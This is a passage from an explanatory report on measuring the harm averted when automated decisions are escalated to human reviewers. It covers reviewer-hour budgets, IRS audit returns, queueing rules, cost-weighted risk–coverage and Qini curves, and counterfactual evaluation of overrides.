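In the worked example, suppose a ten-minute review of a D case would catch 60% of errors, compared with 80% in 20 minutes. The first ten minutes would avert 120 units of harm and the second ten only 40, a rate of 240 units an hour. Reviewers could avert 384 units an hour by moving on to group C instead. With the shorter reviews, they would finish D in under 17 hours, get through 400 C cases and avert 24,800 units in total. That is 11% more than with 20-minute reviews, even though they would miss twice as many errors in D.

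### Evidence from tax audits

Economists have measured a similar ratio for tax audits. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) calculates the revenue raised per dollar of audit cost, using internal records of about 710,000 in-person audits of individual returns by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax years 2010 to 2014. Unpaid tax isn't the same as harm, but auditors, like reviewers, have limited time, and their cases differ in both how much they recover and how long they take.

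| Income group | Hours per audit | Cost per audit | Revenue per audit | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 28 | $5,218 | $4,984 | $0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 65 | $15,170 | $95,491 | $6.29 |

An audit in the top group raises 19 times as much as one in the bottom half. It also takes more than twice as long, so it raises about eight times as much per hour. Per dollar spent, it raises about six and a half times as much. Accounting for time and cost narrows the gap, as it does between groups D and C, but here a large gap remains.

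Boning and colleagues also separated average audits from marginal ones. Between the 2010 and 2014 tax years, the share of returns that the IRS audited fell by 40%, but revenue per dollar of auditors' direct wages was almost unchanged, at $11.0 for 2010 and $11.2 for 2014. That average should have risen if the agency had dropped its least productive audits first. A general fall in tax evasion could have hidden an improvement in selection, but the IRS also audits some returns at random, and those showed no such fall.

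The audits that the IRS dropped were therefore about as productive as the ones it kept. The researchers concluded that the IRS was not selecting audits purely for revenue, which matched officials' statements that it also aimed to encourage compliance. In the worked example, the marginal hour is worth less than the average hour because reviewers take the best cases first. If an organisation selects cases differently, the marginal hour may be just as productive as the average one, and better ranking may achieve more than extra staff.

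Marginal audits also cost less than average ones. Auditors' direct wages made up about a fifth of the total cost, and training, management, buildings and other overheads made up the rest. The researchers estimated that 27% of the total would stay fixed if the IRS expanded its audits. On that assumption, an extra dollar spent on audits would raise $1.31 in the bottom half and $8.62 in the top 0.1%. An organisation deciding whether to hire reviewers should likewise count only the costs that would rise, which may be more than wages but less than the average cost of a reviewer hour.

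Boning and colleagues also compared people whom the IRS audited at random with similar people it didn't audit, and found that the audited taxpayers paid more for at least 14 years afterwards. These later payments were worth 3.2 times the initial revenue. Including them raised the return on marginal audits to about $5 per dollar in the bottom half and more than $12 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Review of automated decisions might have lasting effects too, for instance if scammers gave up after losing several adverts, but we can't estimate the size of those effects from the tax results.

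Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, turn these quantities into a rule for choosing individual cases. They use Pakistani income tax returns to estimate each taxpayer's immediate payment after an audit, the effect on later payments and the marginal cost of the audit. Their rule is closer to an escalation policy than a comparison of income groups is, because it relies on estimates of what an audit would change for each person.

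### Comparing policies at equal hours

A policy can raise its hourly average by stopping early. If reviewers checked only the 100 cases in group D, they would avert 480 units an hour, more than the hybrid policy's 448. But they would forgo the 6,400 units that the hybrid policy averts in its remaining hours. Evaluators should therefore give every policy the same number of hours, so that the policy that averts the most harm in total also has the highest hourly figure.

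Giving each policy the same number of cases does not equalize reviewer hours, because some reviews take much longer than others. The hours must also cover the same work under every policy. If one policy produces many unclear cases that a second reviewer must settle, the total should include that reviewer's time.

The best policy may depend on how many reviewer hours are available, so a comparison at one number of hours may not hold at another. Makhijani and colleagues simulated reviews in three groups of queues, with most of the valuable cases in the first and third. In one strategy, reviewers worked through the groups in strict order. In a second, mixed strategy, 60% of their work came from the first and third groups combined and 40% from the second. The strict order had the higher review value when capacity was low, because reviewers spent most of their time on the first group. The mixed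 strategy did better when capacity was higher, because reviewers reached the valuable cases in the third group sooner.

Evaluators can also hold harm averted constant and compare hours, as Gocmen and colleagues do when they report savings in reviewer time. In the worked example, the stakes policy would need 58 hours and 20 minutes to avert the 22,400 units that the hybrid policy averts in 50 hours. The hybrid policy needs 14% fewer hours for the same result, or averts 17% more harm in the same hours. Both figures describe the same advantage, so an evaluator should say whether a percentage refers to hours saved or additional harm averted.

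### When harm builds up in the queue

The example so far ignores delay. When harm builds up while cases wait, the best order of review can change.

Suppose one D case and one C case are waiting, and expected harm grows by 10 units an hour in the D case and 20 in the C case. If the reviewer takes D first, C waits an extra 20 minutes, which adds 6.7 units of expected harm. If the reviewer takes C first, D waits an extra five minutes, which adds 0.8 units. C should therefore go first, although D came first in the earlier ranking.

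In general, a case's score is the harm it does per hour of waiting multiplied by the service rate, the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in an hour. The case with the highest score goes first. Here C scores 20 × 12 = 240 and D scores 10 × 3 = 30. Queueing researchers call this the *cμ* rule, where *c* is the harm per hour of waiting and *μ* is the service rate. According to Gocmen and colleagues, the rule is optimal when each case's harm grows at a constant rate.

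The rule suits a queue that reviewers can clear. If many cases will never be reviewed, a case's remaining harm matters more than its current rate of harm. The D case might continue causing harm for 20 hours and the C case for only two, leaving 200 units at risk in D and 40 in C. A second rule multiplies remaining harm by the service rate. This amounts to ranking by value per minute and puts D first again. The second rule is close to optimal in large, overloaded systems if harm grows steadily and cases drop out of the queue at random at a constant rate.

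Social media posts don't meet these conditions. Makhijani and colleagues point out that arrivals and staffing vary over time, that severity is unknown until someone reviews the post, and that views don't accumulate smoothly. This is one reason they simulate Facebook's queues instead of relying on formulas. The software may also predict the wrong category for a case. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) extends the *cμ* rule to account for these errors, and tests the extension in a simulated moderation system built from real online comments.

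Gocmen and colleagues use a small example to show how both rules fail when future views are uncertain. In each period one text post and one video arrive, and the reviewer can check one post. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. Every unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. Half the videos then stop causing harm, and the other half cause 6 units in each of the next four periods. The reviewer can't tell the two kinds of video apart at first.

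Both rules send the reviewer to each new video, so every text does its full 10 units of harm. The reviewer does better by letting new videos wait one period, then reviewing only those that have taken off, and checking new texts in the periods in between. Each video then does 3 units of harm before anyone can act, and half of the texts do 10, so average harm falls from 10 units a period to 8. Reviewing a post immediately uses time that could avert more harm once the reviewer knows more.

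To apply this idea to a large queue, Gocmen and colleagues assign a value to the reviewer time each review takes, based on how scarce reviewers are. A post's future harm then counts only up to that value, because the service could review the post later if it spread widely. Like the value of the marginal hour, this value represents what reviewers could achieve elsewhere.

Lykouris and Weng consider the earlier decision of whether a post should join the queue at all. An error on an unreviewed post can do harm for as long as people view the post. Review limits that harm to the time before a reviewer reaches the post, but it also makes other posts wait. Their rule admits a post when the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. The expected harm required for admission therefore increases with the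 length of the queue.

They show why this matters with a queue in which one post arrives each period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. If the service reviews nothing, it suffers the full loss from the software's errors. If it sends everything to review in order of arrival, the queue keeps growing, so reviewers eventually reach posts only after people have stopped viewing them, and the service still suffers at least two-thirds of that loss. Admitting half of the posts and reviewing them promptly would halve the loss. Fixed thresholds can fail in the same way as reviewing everything, because they don't account for the queue's length.

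In a simulation where capacity alternated between nine reviewers and two, Lykouris and Weng's rule stayed close to an idealised benchmark, while five policies that ignored congestion did much worse. The advantage would probably be smaller in a queue that always put the most valuable case first, since low-value cases at the back would delay few others. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If reviewers caught far fewer errors in some types of post than in others, the rule would overvalue those types and send too many of them to review.

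## Risk–coverage curves weighted by cost

So far, the worked example has compared the policies at 50 reviewer hours. An organisation deciding how many reviewers to employ needs the same comparison at other numbers of hours, and a curve can show all of these comparisons at once. Machine learning researchers use the similar risk–coverage curve, but its axes measure errors and cases instead of harm and hours. An evaluator can convert it by changing one axis at a time.

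### Selective risk and generalized risk

A risk–coverage curve plots the risk in the cases a policy does not escalate against coverage, the share of all cases that they make up. At the right-hand end, coverage is 100% and nobody reviews anything. Further left, the policy escalates more cases. Researchers usually escalate the least confident decisions first, but an evaluator can draw the curve for any order.

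There are two definitions of risk:

selective risk = unreviewed errors ÷ unreviewed cases

generalized risk = unreviewed errors ÷ all cases

Selective risk is the chance that an unreviewed decision is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance that a decision picked from the whole workload is both wrong and unreviewed, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. Neither measure includes errors in reviewed cases, even those the reviewer misses.

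Selective risk and generalized risk can move in opposite directions. In the worked example, both are 9.98% without review. Under the easy-cases policy, 50 hours of review remove 1,500 cases from the software's workload but only 15 errors. Selective risk rises to 11.56% because the remaining cases are harder on average, while generalized risk falls to 9.83%. Escalating another case can raise selective risk but never generalized risk. Lonkar similarly notes that a stricter confidence threshold doesn't guarantee a lower selective risk.

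### Why confident errors distort the usual summary

Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the area beneath it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. If *R*(*κ*) is the selective risk at coverage *κ*, the two areas are:

AURC = ∫₀¹ *R*(*κ*) d*κ*

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ *κR*(*κ*) d*κ*

AURC is the area under the selective-risk curve, and AUGRC is the area under the generalized-risk curve. Lower is better for both. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the main measure of how well a system detects its own errors. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), who include three of the same researchers, argued against AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

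They object that AURC gives too much weight to errors the software makes with high confidence. Suppose the most confident of 10,000 decisions is wrong. When the software decides only that case, selective risk is 100%. The error still adds 10 percentage points when the software decides ten cases, and one point when it decides 100. It adds only 0.01 points to generalized risk, however many cases the software decides.

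*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight that AURC gives each error, which is −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases in which the software is no more confident than in this one. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a weight of 6.9, ten times as much. In AUGRC the weight is *G*, so the second error counts only twice as much as the first.

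As a result, a better system can have a worse AURC. Traub and colleagues found an example in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. One method made fewer errors than another and ranked them better by confidence, but had a worse AURC because of a few very confident errors. Many of the photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

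Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets. On five of them, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, but the argument for AUGRC rests on how the two measures weight errors. An evaluator might reasonably want to penalise confident errors more heavily, for instance because staff are less likely to question them. The extra weight AURC gives them, however, comes from dividing by a small number of cases and is unrelated to harm.

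AUGRC also has a limitation when policies differ only in the order of the queue, because it measures how early errors come up for review but ignores their size. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, for a fixed classifier, AUGRC ranks confidence scores exactly as AUROC does. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error comes ahead of a randomly chosen correct decision in the review queue. Every policy in the worked example starts from the same decisions, so AUGRC would put the uncertainty policy first.

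### The first change: weighting errors by harm

To include harm, the evaluator replaces the number of unreviewed errors with the total harm they do. Traub and colleagues warn that errors that differ in harm may make the distortion in AURC worse, so generalized risk is the better starting point. The table shows the effect in the worked example when each policy escalates 300 cases, leaving coverage at 97%.

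| Policy | Unreviewed errors | Generalized risk | Unreviewed harm | Reviewer hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (B) | 908 | 9.08% | 64,700 | 15 |
| Hybrid (D, then C) | 974 | 9.74% | 37,600 | 50 |
| Stakes (C) | 992 | 9.92% | 53,600 | 25 |
| Easy cases (A) | 995 | 9.95% | 65,570 | 10 |

The uncertainty policy leaves the fewest errors unreviewed, but those errors do 72% more harm than the ones left by the hybrid policy. When the policies are ranked by harm, the hybrid policy is first and the stakes policy second.

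When errors differ in harm, no single confidence threshold gives the best policy. Lonkar derives the threshold for an individual case. Review is worthwhile if the software's probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/h, where r is the probability of error after review, c is the cost of review, and h is the harm of an error.

Suppose that a reviewer hour is worth 384 units, the value of the marginal hour at 50 hours. A 20-minute review in group D uses 128 units' worth of reviewer time. With a 4% chance of error remaining after review, the threshold is 83.2%, so review is worthwhile because the software is right on only 80% of these cases. In group C the threshold is 98%, exactly the software's accuracy, so one more review neither gains nor loses anything. In group B a review uses 19.2 units' worth of time and an error does only 10 units of harm, so review is not worthwhile at any level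 of software confidence.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) applies a similar weighting to classifiers. Its measure, normalized excess cost, divides the total cost of the cases a classifier gets wrong by the total cost of all cases. If every case has the same cost, it equals the error rate. In the worked example without review, the software gets 9.98% of cases wrong, but its normalized excess cost is only 3.3%, or 65,600 units of harm out of the 1,990,000 that would result if every decision were wrong.

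Most classification datasets don't record harm, so Kang and Mussmann derived costs from other information. For online comments, they used the votes of the people who had labelled them as toxic or not. A comment on which all ten labellers agreed has about seven times the cost of one that split them six to four. A simple classifier got 5.3% of the comments wrong but had a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments the labellers had disagreed about.

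These costs measure how clear-cut a case is, which can differ greatly from the harm an error does. Under the voting formula, an obvious insult read by two people could count for more than a disputed health claim read by a million. Kang and Mussmann suggest using external costs, such as the effect on users or legal liability, where they exist. Evaluators of escalation policies should prefer these, because vote-based costs give the least weight to ambiguous cases, some of which, like those in group D, do a great deal of harm.

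Kang and Mussmann's weighting lowered classifiers' scores but barely changed their ranking, which closely matched the ranking by error rate. In the worked example, weighting by harm completely changes the ranking of the policies, partly because each policy determines which errors go to reviewers, drawing from groups that differ widely in harm per error.

The earlier test by Park and colleagues also shows that the choice of vertical axis can determine which queue performs better. The queue that considered repairability and severity as well as risk left fewer wrong answers after possible repairs. But when the researchers weighted errors by severity, the queue based on risk alone did better, leaving 55% of the weighted errors unreviewed compared with 67%.

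### The second change: replacing cases with reviewer hours

Even when cases are weighted by harm, policies that review the same number of cases can use different amounts of reviewer time. The 300 cases in the previous table take 50 hours under the hybrid policy but only 15 under the uncertainty policy. The evaluator therefore replaces the share of cases on the horizontal axis with reviewer hours. Plotting harm averted instead of unreviewed harm is also convenient because the curve then starts at zero and rises. In the worked example, harm averted is 80% of the expected harm in the reviewed cases, because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors.

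This second change narrows the gap between the two leading policies. When each escalates 300 cases, the hybrid policy averts 22,400 units and the stakes policy 9,600, but the stakes policy uses only half of the 50 hours. With all 50 hours, the stakes policy averts 19,200 units, and the hybrid policy's lead shrinks from 133% to 17%.

Marketing and economics already use a curve of this kind, the Qini curve, which plots the total benefit of an intervention, such as a discount, against its budget. In *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021) note that earlier methods for estimating Qini curves assumed that everyone cost the same to treat, so counting people was equivalent to counting cost. They extend the curve to cases where costs vary.

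They illustrate the difference with a hospital that has 100 intensive-care beds and two types of patient. Admission raises the first type's chance of survival by ten percentage points but takes up a bed for 20 days. For the second type, the gain is five points and the stay is five days. The first type benefits more per patient, but admitting only the second would save one life a day, compared with one every two days if the hospital admitted only the first. Groups D and C in the worked example differ in the same way, although D remains ahead after accounting for time.

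The hospital in this example knows how long each patient will stay. Kalashnov and colleagues show that when costs are uncertain, the best score is the expected benefit divided by the expected cost. An organisation that can predict review times only roughly should therefore estimate the average harm averted and the average review time for similar cases, then divide the harm by the time.

### The example at different numbers of hours

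The next table gives points on the converted curves. It includes a simple baseline in which reviewers take cases at random.

| Policy | Harm averted in 25 hours | In 50 hours | In 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 12,000 | 22,400 | 41,600 |
| Stakes | 9,600 | 19,200 | 40,800 |
| Cases at random | 2,863 | 5,725 | 11,450 |
| Uncertainty | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Easy cases | 60 | 120 | 240 |

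The hybrid policy's lead over the stakes policy is 25% at 25 hours, 17% at 50 and only 2% at 100. The curves meet at 44,800 units after about 108 hours, when reviewers have finished groups C and D under both policies and the order of review no longer matters. The hybrid policy is therefore most useful to an organisation without enough reviewer hours to finish both groups.

The random baseline averts about 115 units an hour, more than twice as much as the uncertainty policy. Random selection does better because some of its cases come from groups C and D, while the uncertainty policy gives reviewers only group B cases for the first 150 hours. Kalashnov and colleagues define a policy's lift as its advantage over random selection at the same budget. At 50 hours, the hybrid policy's lift is 16,675 units and the uncertainty policy's is −3,325. An evaluator who compared the uncertainty policy only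 with no review would miss that it does worse than random selection.

### What the shape of a curve reveals

The slope of each curve is the value of one more reviewer hour. Under the hybrid policy, the slope falls when reviewers move from group D to group C after 33 hours, and again when they move to group B after 108 hours. Under the stakes policy, it starts at 384 and rises to 480 after 75 hours, when reviewers finish group C and start on group D. This increase means the queue is badly ordered, because reviewers do the more valuable work second.

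The best-ordered curve never steepens. Suppose that one did. Reviewers would then spend some minute on work that averts *a* units of harm and a later minute on work that averts *b* units, where *b* is greater than *a*. Swapping the two minutes would raise the cumulative harm averted by *b* − *a* at every moment between them and leave the total unchanged once both are over, so the original order was not the best.

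Moving all of group D ahead of group C takes a series of such swaps and turns the stakes policy into the hybrid policy. Between 33 and 75 hours, the improved order averts 3,200 more units. The proof assumes that reviewers can divide their work into small pieces and that a review is worth the same whenever it happens, so it doesn't cover queues in which harm builds up.

Kalashnov and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that one ranking is best at every budget when cases are small and their value is fixed. In that case, an organisation that gains reviewer hours can keep its queue and work further down it.

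A curve that never steepens can still come from a poorly ordered queue. Random selection, for example, produces a straight line even when valuable cases are scattered through the queue. To find them, an evaluator has to split the reviewed cases by a characteristic that was available to the system in advance, such as audience size, and compare the harm averted per hour in each group.

### Crossing curves and fixed budgets

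When one policy's curve is above another's at every number of hours, that policy is better for any budget. When the curves cross, the better policy depends on the budget, and the one with the larger area under its curve may be the wrong choice. In the worked example, the uncertainty policy overtakes random selection after about 177 hours, once reviewers have finished group B and most of D. Over the 458 hours needed to review everything, the area under its curve is 19% larger than the area under the random line. Yet a team with 50 hours would avert less than half as much harm with the uncertainty policy as with random selection. The areas are misleading for this team because they come mostly from hours beyond its budget.

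Kang and Mussmann found that harm-weighted curves crossed on real data. They trained classifiers to spot injured turkeys in barn-camera photographs, comparing ordinary training with training that gave costly examples more weight. The cost-weighted version had higher normalized excess cost when the software kept less than about half of the photographs and left the rest for human review, but lower when it kept more than about 70%. A farm that could check only one photograph in ten would therefore do better with cost-weighted training, while one that could check six in ten would do better with ordinary training. On a second dataset, of plant photographs, the cost-weighted version was worse at every level of coverage.

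The same problem can arise in medicine. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compare ten policies for referring photographs of the retina to a specialist. They measure what share of the serious cases the software keeps are wrongly classified as safe, and summarise each policy by an area. Suppose one policy does better than another when the software keeps 50% to 70% of the photographs, but worse when it keeps 80%. It could have the better area and still miss more serious disease in a clinic that can review only one photograph in five.

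*One Score, Two Decisions* compares two confidence scores in a test that matched medical terms to database entries. One score did better on area under the risk–coverage curve, but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a fixed 10% operating point. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the test shows only that the two methods of comparison can disagree.

A team with a fixed budget should therefore compare the heights of the curves at that budget. If staffing varies between, say, 40 and 60 hours, it can average the heights over that range. Traub and colleagues suggest a similar partial area for applications where some coverage levels are irrelevant. The area under the whole curve is more useful to researchers developing a general method who don't know who will use it.

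Comparing whole curves also requires more labels, meaning cases with an established right answer. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons across nine datasets to find how many labels would settle which classifier had the best AUGRC. Even when the labels were chosen with hindsight, an average of 56% to 57% of all cases needed them. Labeling only the cases on which the classifiers disagreed was enough to settle which was more accurate.

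Comparing the policies at a fixed budget takes far fewer labels. At 50 hours, the hybrid policy covers 100 cases in D and 200 in C, and the stakes policy covers 600 in C. If the 200 are among the 600, the policies differ on only 500 of the 10,000 cases, so labeling those 500 is enough to determine which policy did better on this batch. Kuboyama's figures are for certainty about a particular set of cases. A random sample can give an estimate from fewer labels, with a margin of error.

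### Confidence bands when a few errors dominate

That margin can be large when most of the harm comes from a few errors, so weighting by harm makes the measure noisier as well as more relevant. In 50 hours under the stakes policy, reviewers correct an average of 9.6 errors, each worth 2,000 units. Across many similar batches of cases, the number corrected would usually fall between 4 and 16 by chance alone, so the harm averted would usually range from 8,000 to 32,000 units. Under the uncertainty policy, reviewers correct about 240 errors worth 10 units each, and the harm averted would usually stay between about 2,100 and 2,700 units.

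One batch is enough to show that the stakes policy beats the uncertainty policy, because their usual ranges are far apart. But a single batch can't reliably distinguish the stakes policy from the hybrid policy. The expected difference between them is 3,200 units, and its standard deviation is about 6,200 even when both policies work on the same batch. The evaluator would need about 15 batches to shrink the 95% margin of error to 3,200 units.

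Evaluators often bootstrap a confidence band around the curve by repeatedly resampling the observed cases and recalculating the curve. Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* that their bootstrap intervals are exact in large samples for any single point on a Qini curve. This suits a team with a fixed budget, which needs to compare policies at only one point.

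Whether a sample is large enough depends on the number of harmful errors as well as the number of cases. A batch of 10,000 cases may contain only 18 errors from group C. If one in a thousand group C errors did 100 times the usual harm, most batches would contain no such error. Bootstrapping a batch without one would give a band that is too narrow, because resampling can't produce an error that isn't in the batch. Kalashnov and colleagues add that, when outcomes include rare extremes, expected value may be the wrong objective. An organisation that fears a single catastrophic error may want a limit on the worst cases as well as a measure of the average harm averted.

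## Errors that review caught and that would otherwise have stood

The worked example assumes how many errors reviewers correct and how much harm each error would have done. A real organisation knows what its reviewers decided, but to calculate harm averted it also needs to know the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if it had handled the case the other way.

The counterfactual for an escalated case consists of the decision the software would have issued without a reviewer and the harm that would have followed. An organisation can easily record the decision, but it can only estimate the harm.

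### The decision that would have stood

The software's decision on an escalated case isn't always obvious. Content moderation commonly uses two thresholds, and the software sends posts that score between them to a queue without making a decision. The evaluator then has to ask what would happen to a queued post if no reviewer ever opened it.

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 70% chance of breaking the rules, and the post stays visible until a reviewer removes it. Without review the post would have stayed up, so the evaluator should compare the reviewer's decision with leaving it up. If the evaluator instead treated the classifier's likelier answer as its decision, the reviewer would seem to have agreed with the software and averted no harm.

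### What a count of overrides leaves out

The number of overrides, cases in which a reviewer changed the software's decision, is the easiest figure to collect but a poor substitute for the number of errors corrected, partly because reviewers make mistakes. Under the stakes policy in the worked example, reviewers see 600 cases from group C and correct 9.6 of the software's 12 errors. If they also reversed 1% of the 588 correct decisions, they would add 5.9 mistaken overrides. The organisation would then count about 15.5 overrides, 38% of them mistaken. In group B, where the software errs far more often, the same 1% would add only seven mistaken overrides to 240 correct ones.

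Some overrides reflect taste, and replacing one defensible decision with another averts little harm. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of galaxies that 30 people had each classified as smooth or not. One of the 30, picked at random for each photograph, agreed with the majority only about 74% of the time. Reviewers who judge sarcasm or insults may disagree at a similar rate.

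Reviewers may also approve the software's suggestion when it is wrong, so overrides undercount its errors. Under the uncertainty policy, reviewers approve 60 of the 300 errors they see. An evaluator who treated their decisions as correct would count only the 240 errors they corrected and report a catch rate of 100% instead of 80%. The mistaken approvals don't distort harm averted, since the harm occurs with or without the review, but they hide how much more harm better reviewers could avert.

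Finally, an appeal might have corrected the error anyway. Suppose that the 10 units of harm from wrongly removing a comment are spread evenly over ten days, and that 30% of authors would have won an appeal after four days. Appeals would then have prevented 1.8 units on average, so an immediate correction by a reviewer averts the other 8.2. The adjustment is probably smaller for scams that the software left up, because people often don't recognise a scam, and so don't report it, until they lose money.

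### Logging, blind review and second readings

An organisation can deal with most of these problems by logging the software's decision before the reviewer opens the case, along with the software version, the score and the post's audience so far. Running the software again months later is less reliable, because the developers may have trained a newer version on the reviewer's correction. The new version would then get the case right, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that review had changed nothing.

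To find out how far reviewers follow the software, the organisation can hide the software's decision in a random share of reviews and compare the catch rate and the rate of wrong reversals between blind and ordinary reviews. Only a share should be blind, because reviewers may work differently when they can't see the decision, and the aim is to measure review as it normally happens.

Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bondi and colleagues told people that software had deferred a wildlife photograph from an automatic camera to them. Knowing this made people more accurate where the software would have been right, but had no clear effect where it would have been wrong. Among moderators, a similar effect would mean fewer wrong reversals but no more corrections.

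The reference answer comes from a second reading, in which another reviewer judges the case without seeing either earlier decision. A third reviewer settles any disagreement. To measure harm averted, the organisation only needs second readings of overrides, because confirming the logged decision leaves the harm the same as it would have been without review, even if that decision was wrong. Under the stakes policy, that means rereading about 16 cases instead of 600, or roughly 80 minutes of work. If the service hides posts while they wait for review, even a confirmed decision can change the harm, and the evaluator has to count the delay separately. To estimate the catch rate, the organisation must also reread a random sample of confirmed decisions, because the missed errors are among them.

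Second readers can miss the same things as the first reviewer. A scam that looks exactly like an ordinary advert may fool both, so later evidence such as refund claims is a better reference where it exists.

### When the software's decisions are on record

Palomba and colleagues describe this comparison in terms of potential outcomes, which statisticians use to study the effects of drugs and policies. The two potential outcomes for each case are the result if a reviewer decides and the result if the software does. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the effect of escalating a case is the reviewer's score minus the software's. It is +1 when the reviewer corrects an error, −1 when the reviewer overturns a correct decision, and 0 otherwise.

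If an organisation logs the software's decisions and establishes the right answers, it knows the outcome of every escalated case both with review and without it. The average effect of review on those cases is then the reviewers' accuracy minus the software's accuracy on the same cases, whether or not they resemble the rest of the workload. In most studies, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes, because a patient, for example, either takes the drug or doesn't.

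Multiplying this average effect by the share of cases escalated gives the change in system accuracy, as in the earlier break-even calculation. Palomba and colleagues point out that dividing the change in accuracy by the share escalated gives the average effect. Under the uncertainty policy, an outside auditor might know only that the organisation escalated 10% of cases and that system accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. The auditor could divide 2.4 by 0.10 to find that reviewers were 24 percentage points more accurate than the software on those cases, without seeing any individual decision.

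The method requires that the handling of one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which fails if a long review leaves other harmful posts waiting. It also requires known correct answers and a record of what the reviewers decided. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its comparisons rely on labelled cases with recorded expert answers, and that missing labels or changes in how experts behave would need a different model.

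Palomba and colleagues tried the framework on seven deferral systems and five datasets, one of them synthetic. They trained each system on 70% of the cases, used 10% to set the escalation thresholds and tested it on the remaining 20%. For each dataset, the table shows the system they picked as most accurate, at the threshold meant to escalate a fifth of the cases.

| Dataset | Software alone | People alone | Software with review | Average effect on escalated cases |
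|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | +39.6 points |
| Everyday objects | 93.9% | 95.8% | 97.8% | +20.0 points |
| Galaxies | 84.3% | 74.3% | 85.6% | +6.8 points |
| Hate speech | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.3% | +23.2 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.2% | 87.1% | 87.0% | +20.9 points |

The hate-speech results show why the average effect of review shouldn't decide how much to escalate. When a tenth of the posts were escalated, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the software on those posts, and system accuracy was 90.8%. When three-tenths were escalated, the average effect fell to 17.2 points, but system accuracy rose to 93.0%. The extra reviews did less good than the first ones but were still worthwhile, at least if reviewer time isn't counted.

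On the galaxy data, escalation brought no statistically significant gain. People were much less accurate than the software overall, and escalating more than about a third of the photographs made the system worse. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Because they tested 665 hypotheses, they set a very strict significance threshold for each one to avoid false positives. The 6.8-point gain in the table did not meet that threshold, but its uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 13 points, so a useful gain remains possible.

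The X-ray results need similar caution. Readers had to say whether an image showed an airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung. With a fifth of the images escalated, the average effect was 26.2 points for male patients (significant) and 14.5 points for female patients (not significant). The researchers take this to mean that deferral benefits men but not women. However, the estimate for women would have been significant under an ordinary test, and the p-values imply that the 12-point gap between the sexes has a margin of error of about 14 points. The results are a good reason to check each group separately, but they don't establish that women gain nothing. Two of the other systems produced significant gains for women, though both had weaker classifiers, which left people more errors to correct.

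A weak classifier can make review look very effective. In one of the systems, the classifier was right on only 51.2% of the X-rays. On the cases that system escalated at the same threshold, people were 88.7 points more accurate than the classifier, by far the largest effect on any of the real datasets. Yet the system's final accuracy was only 63.2%, compared with 87.0% for the system in the table.

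Harm averted can also rise when the software gets worse. If the error rate in group C doubled to 4%, the stakes policy would avert 38,400 units in 50 hours instead of 19,200, but the harm remaining after review would rise from 46,400 units to 63,200. Evaluators should therefore compare escalation policies on the same software or, if the software differs, compare the harm remaining after review.

### Replacing correctness with harm

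Palomba and colleagues measure correctness, but their framework works with any score that depends on the decision and the right answer. To measure harm averted, the evaluator assigns a harm figure to each combination of decision and right answer, then subtracts the harm under the final decision from the harm under the logged one. The table does this for posts with a large audience, using the earlier figures of 2,000 units for a scam left up and 200 for an innocent post removed.

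| Logged decision | Reviewer's decision | Reference answer | Effect on correctness | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | Remove | Scam | +1 | 2,000 |
| Leave up | Remove | Innocent | −1 | −200 |
| Remove | Leave up | Innocent | +1 | 200 |
| Remove | Leave up | Scam | −1 | −2,000 |
| Either | Same as logged | Either | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that every override under the stakes policy removes a post that the software left up, and that reviewers wrongly remove 1% of the innocent posts. Review then averts 18,024 units of harm, as calculated earlier, or 360 an hour. The same 50 hours produce a net gain of fewer than four correct decisions. An evaluator who multiplied all 15.5 overrides, including the wrong ones, by 2,000 units would report about 31,000 units, which is 72% too many.

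This calculation establishes which decisions changed, but the 2,000 units are still a forecast. The evaluator might base that forecast on what happened to scams that stayed up, but those may differ from the ones reviewers removed, for example by being better disguised or having smaller audiences. A more convincing estimate needs comparable cases that reviewers did not see.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

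Palomba and colleagues find comparable cases near the escalation threshold when the software's decisions on escalated cases are unavailable, for instance because a vendor won't disclose them to an outside auditor. They use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it.

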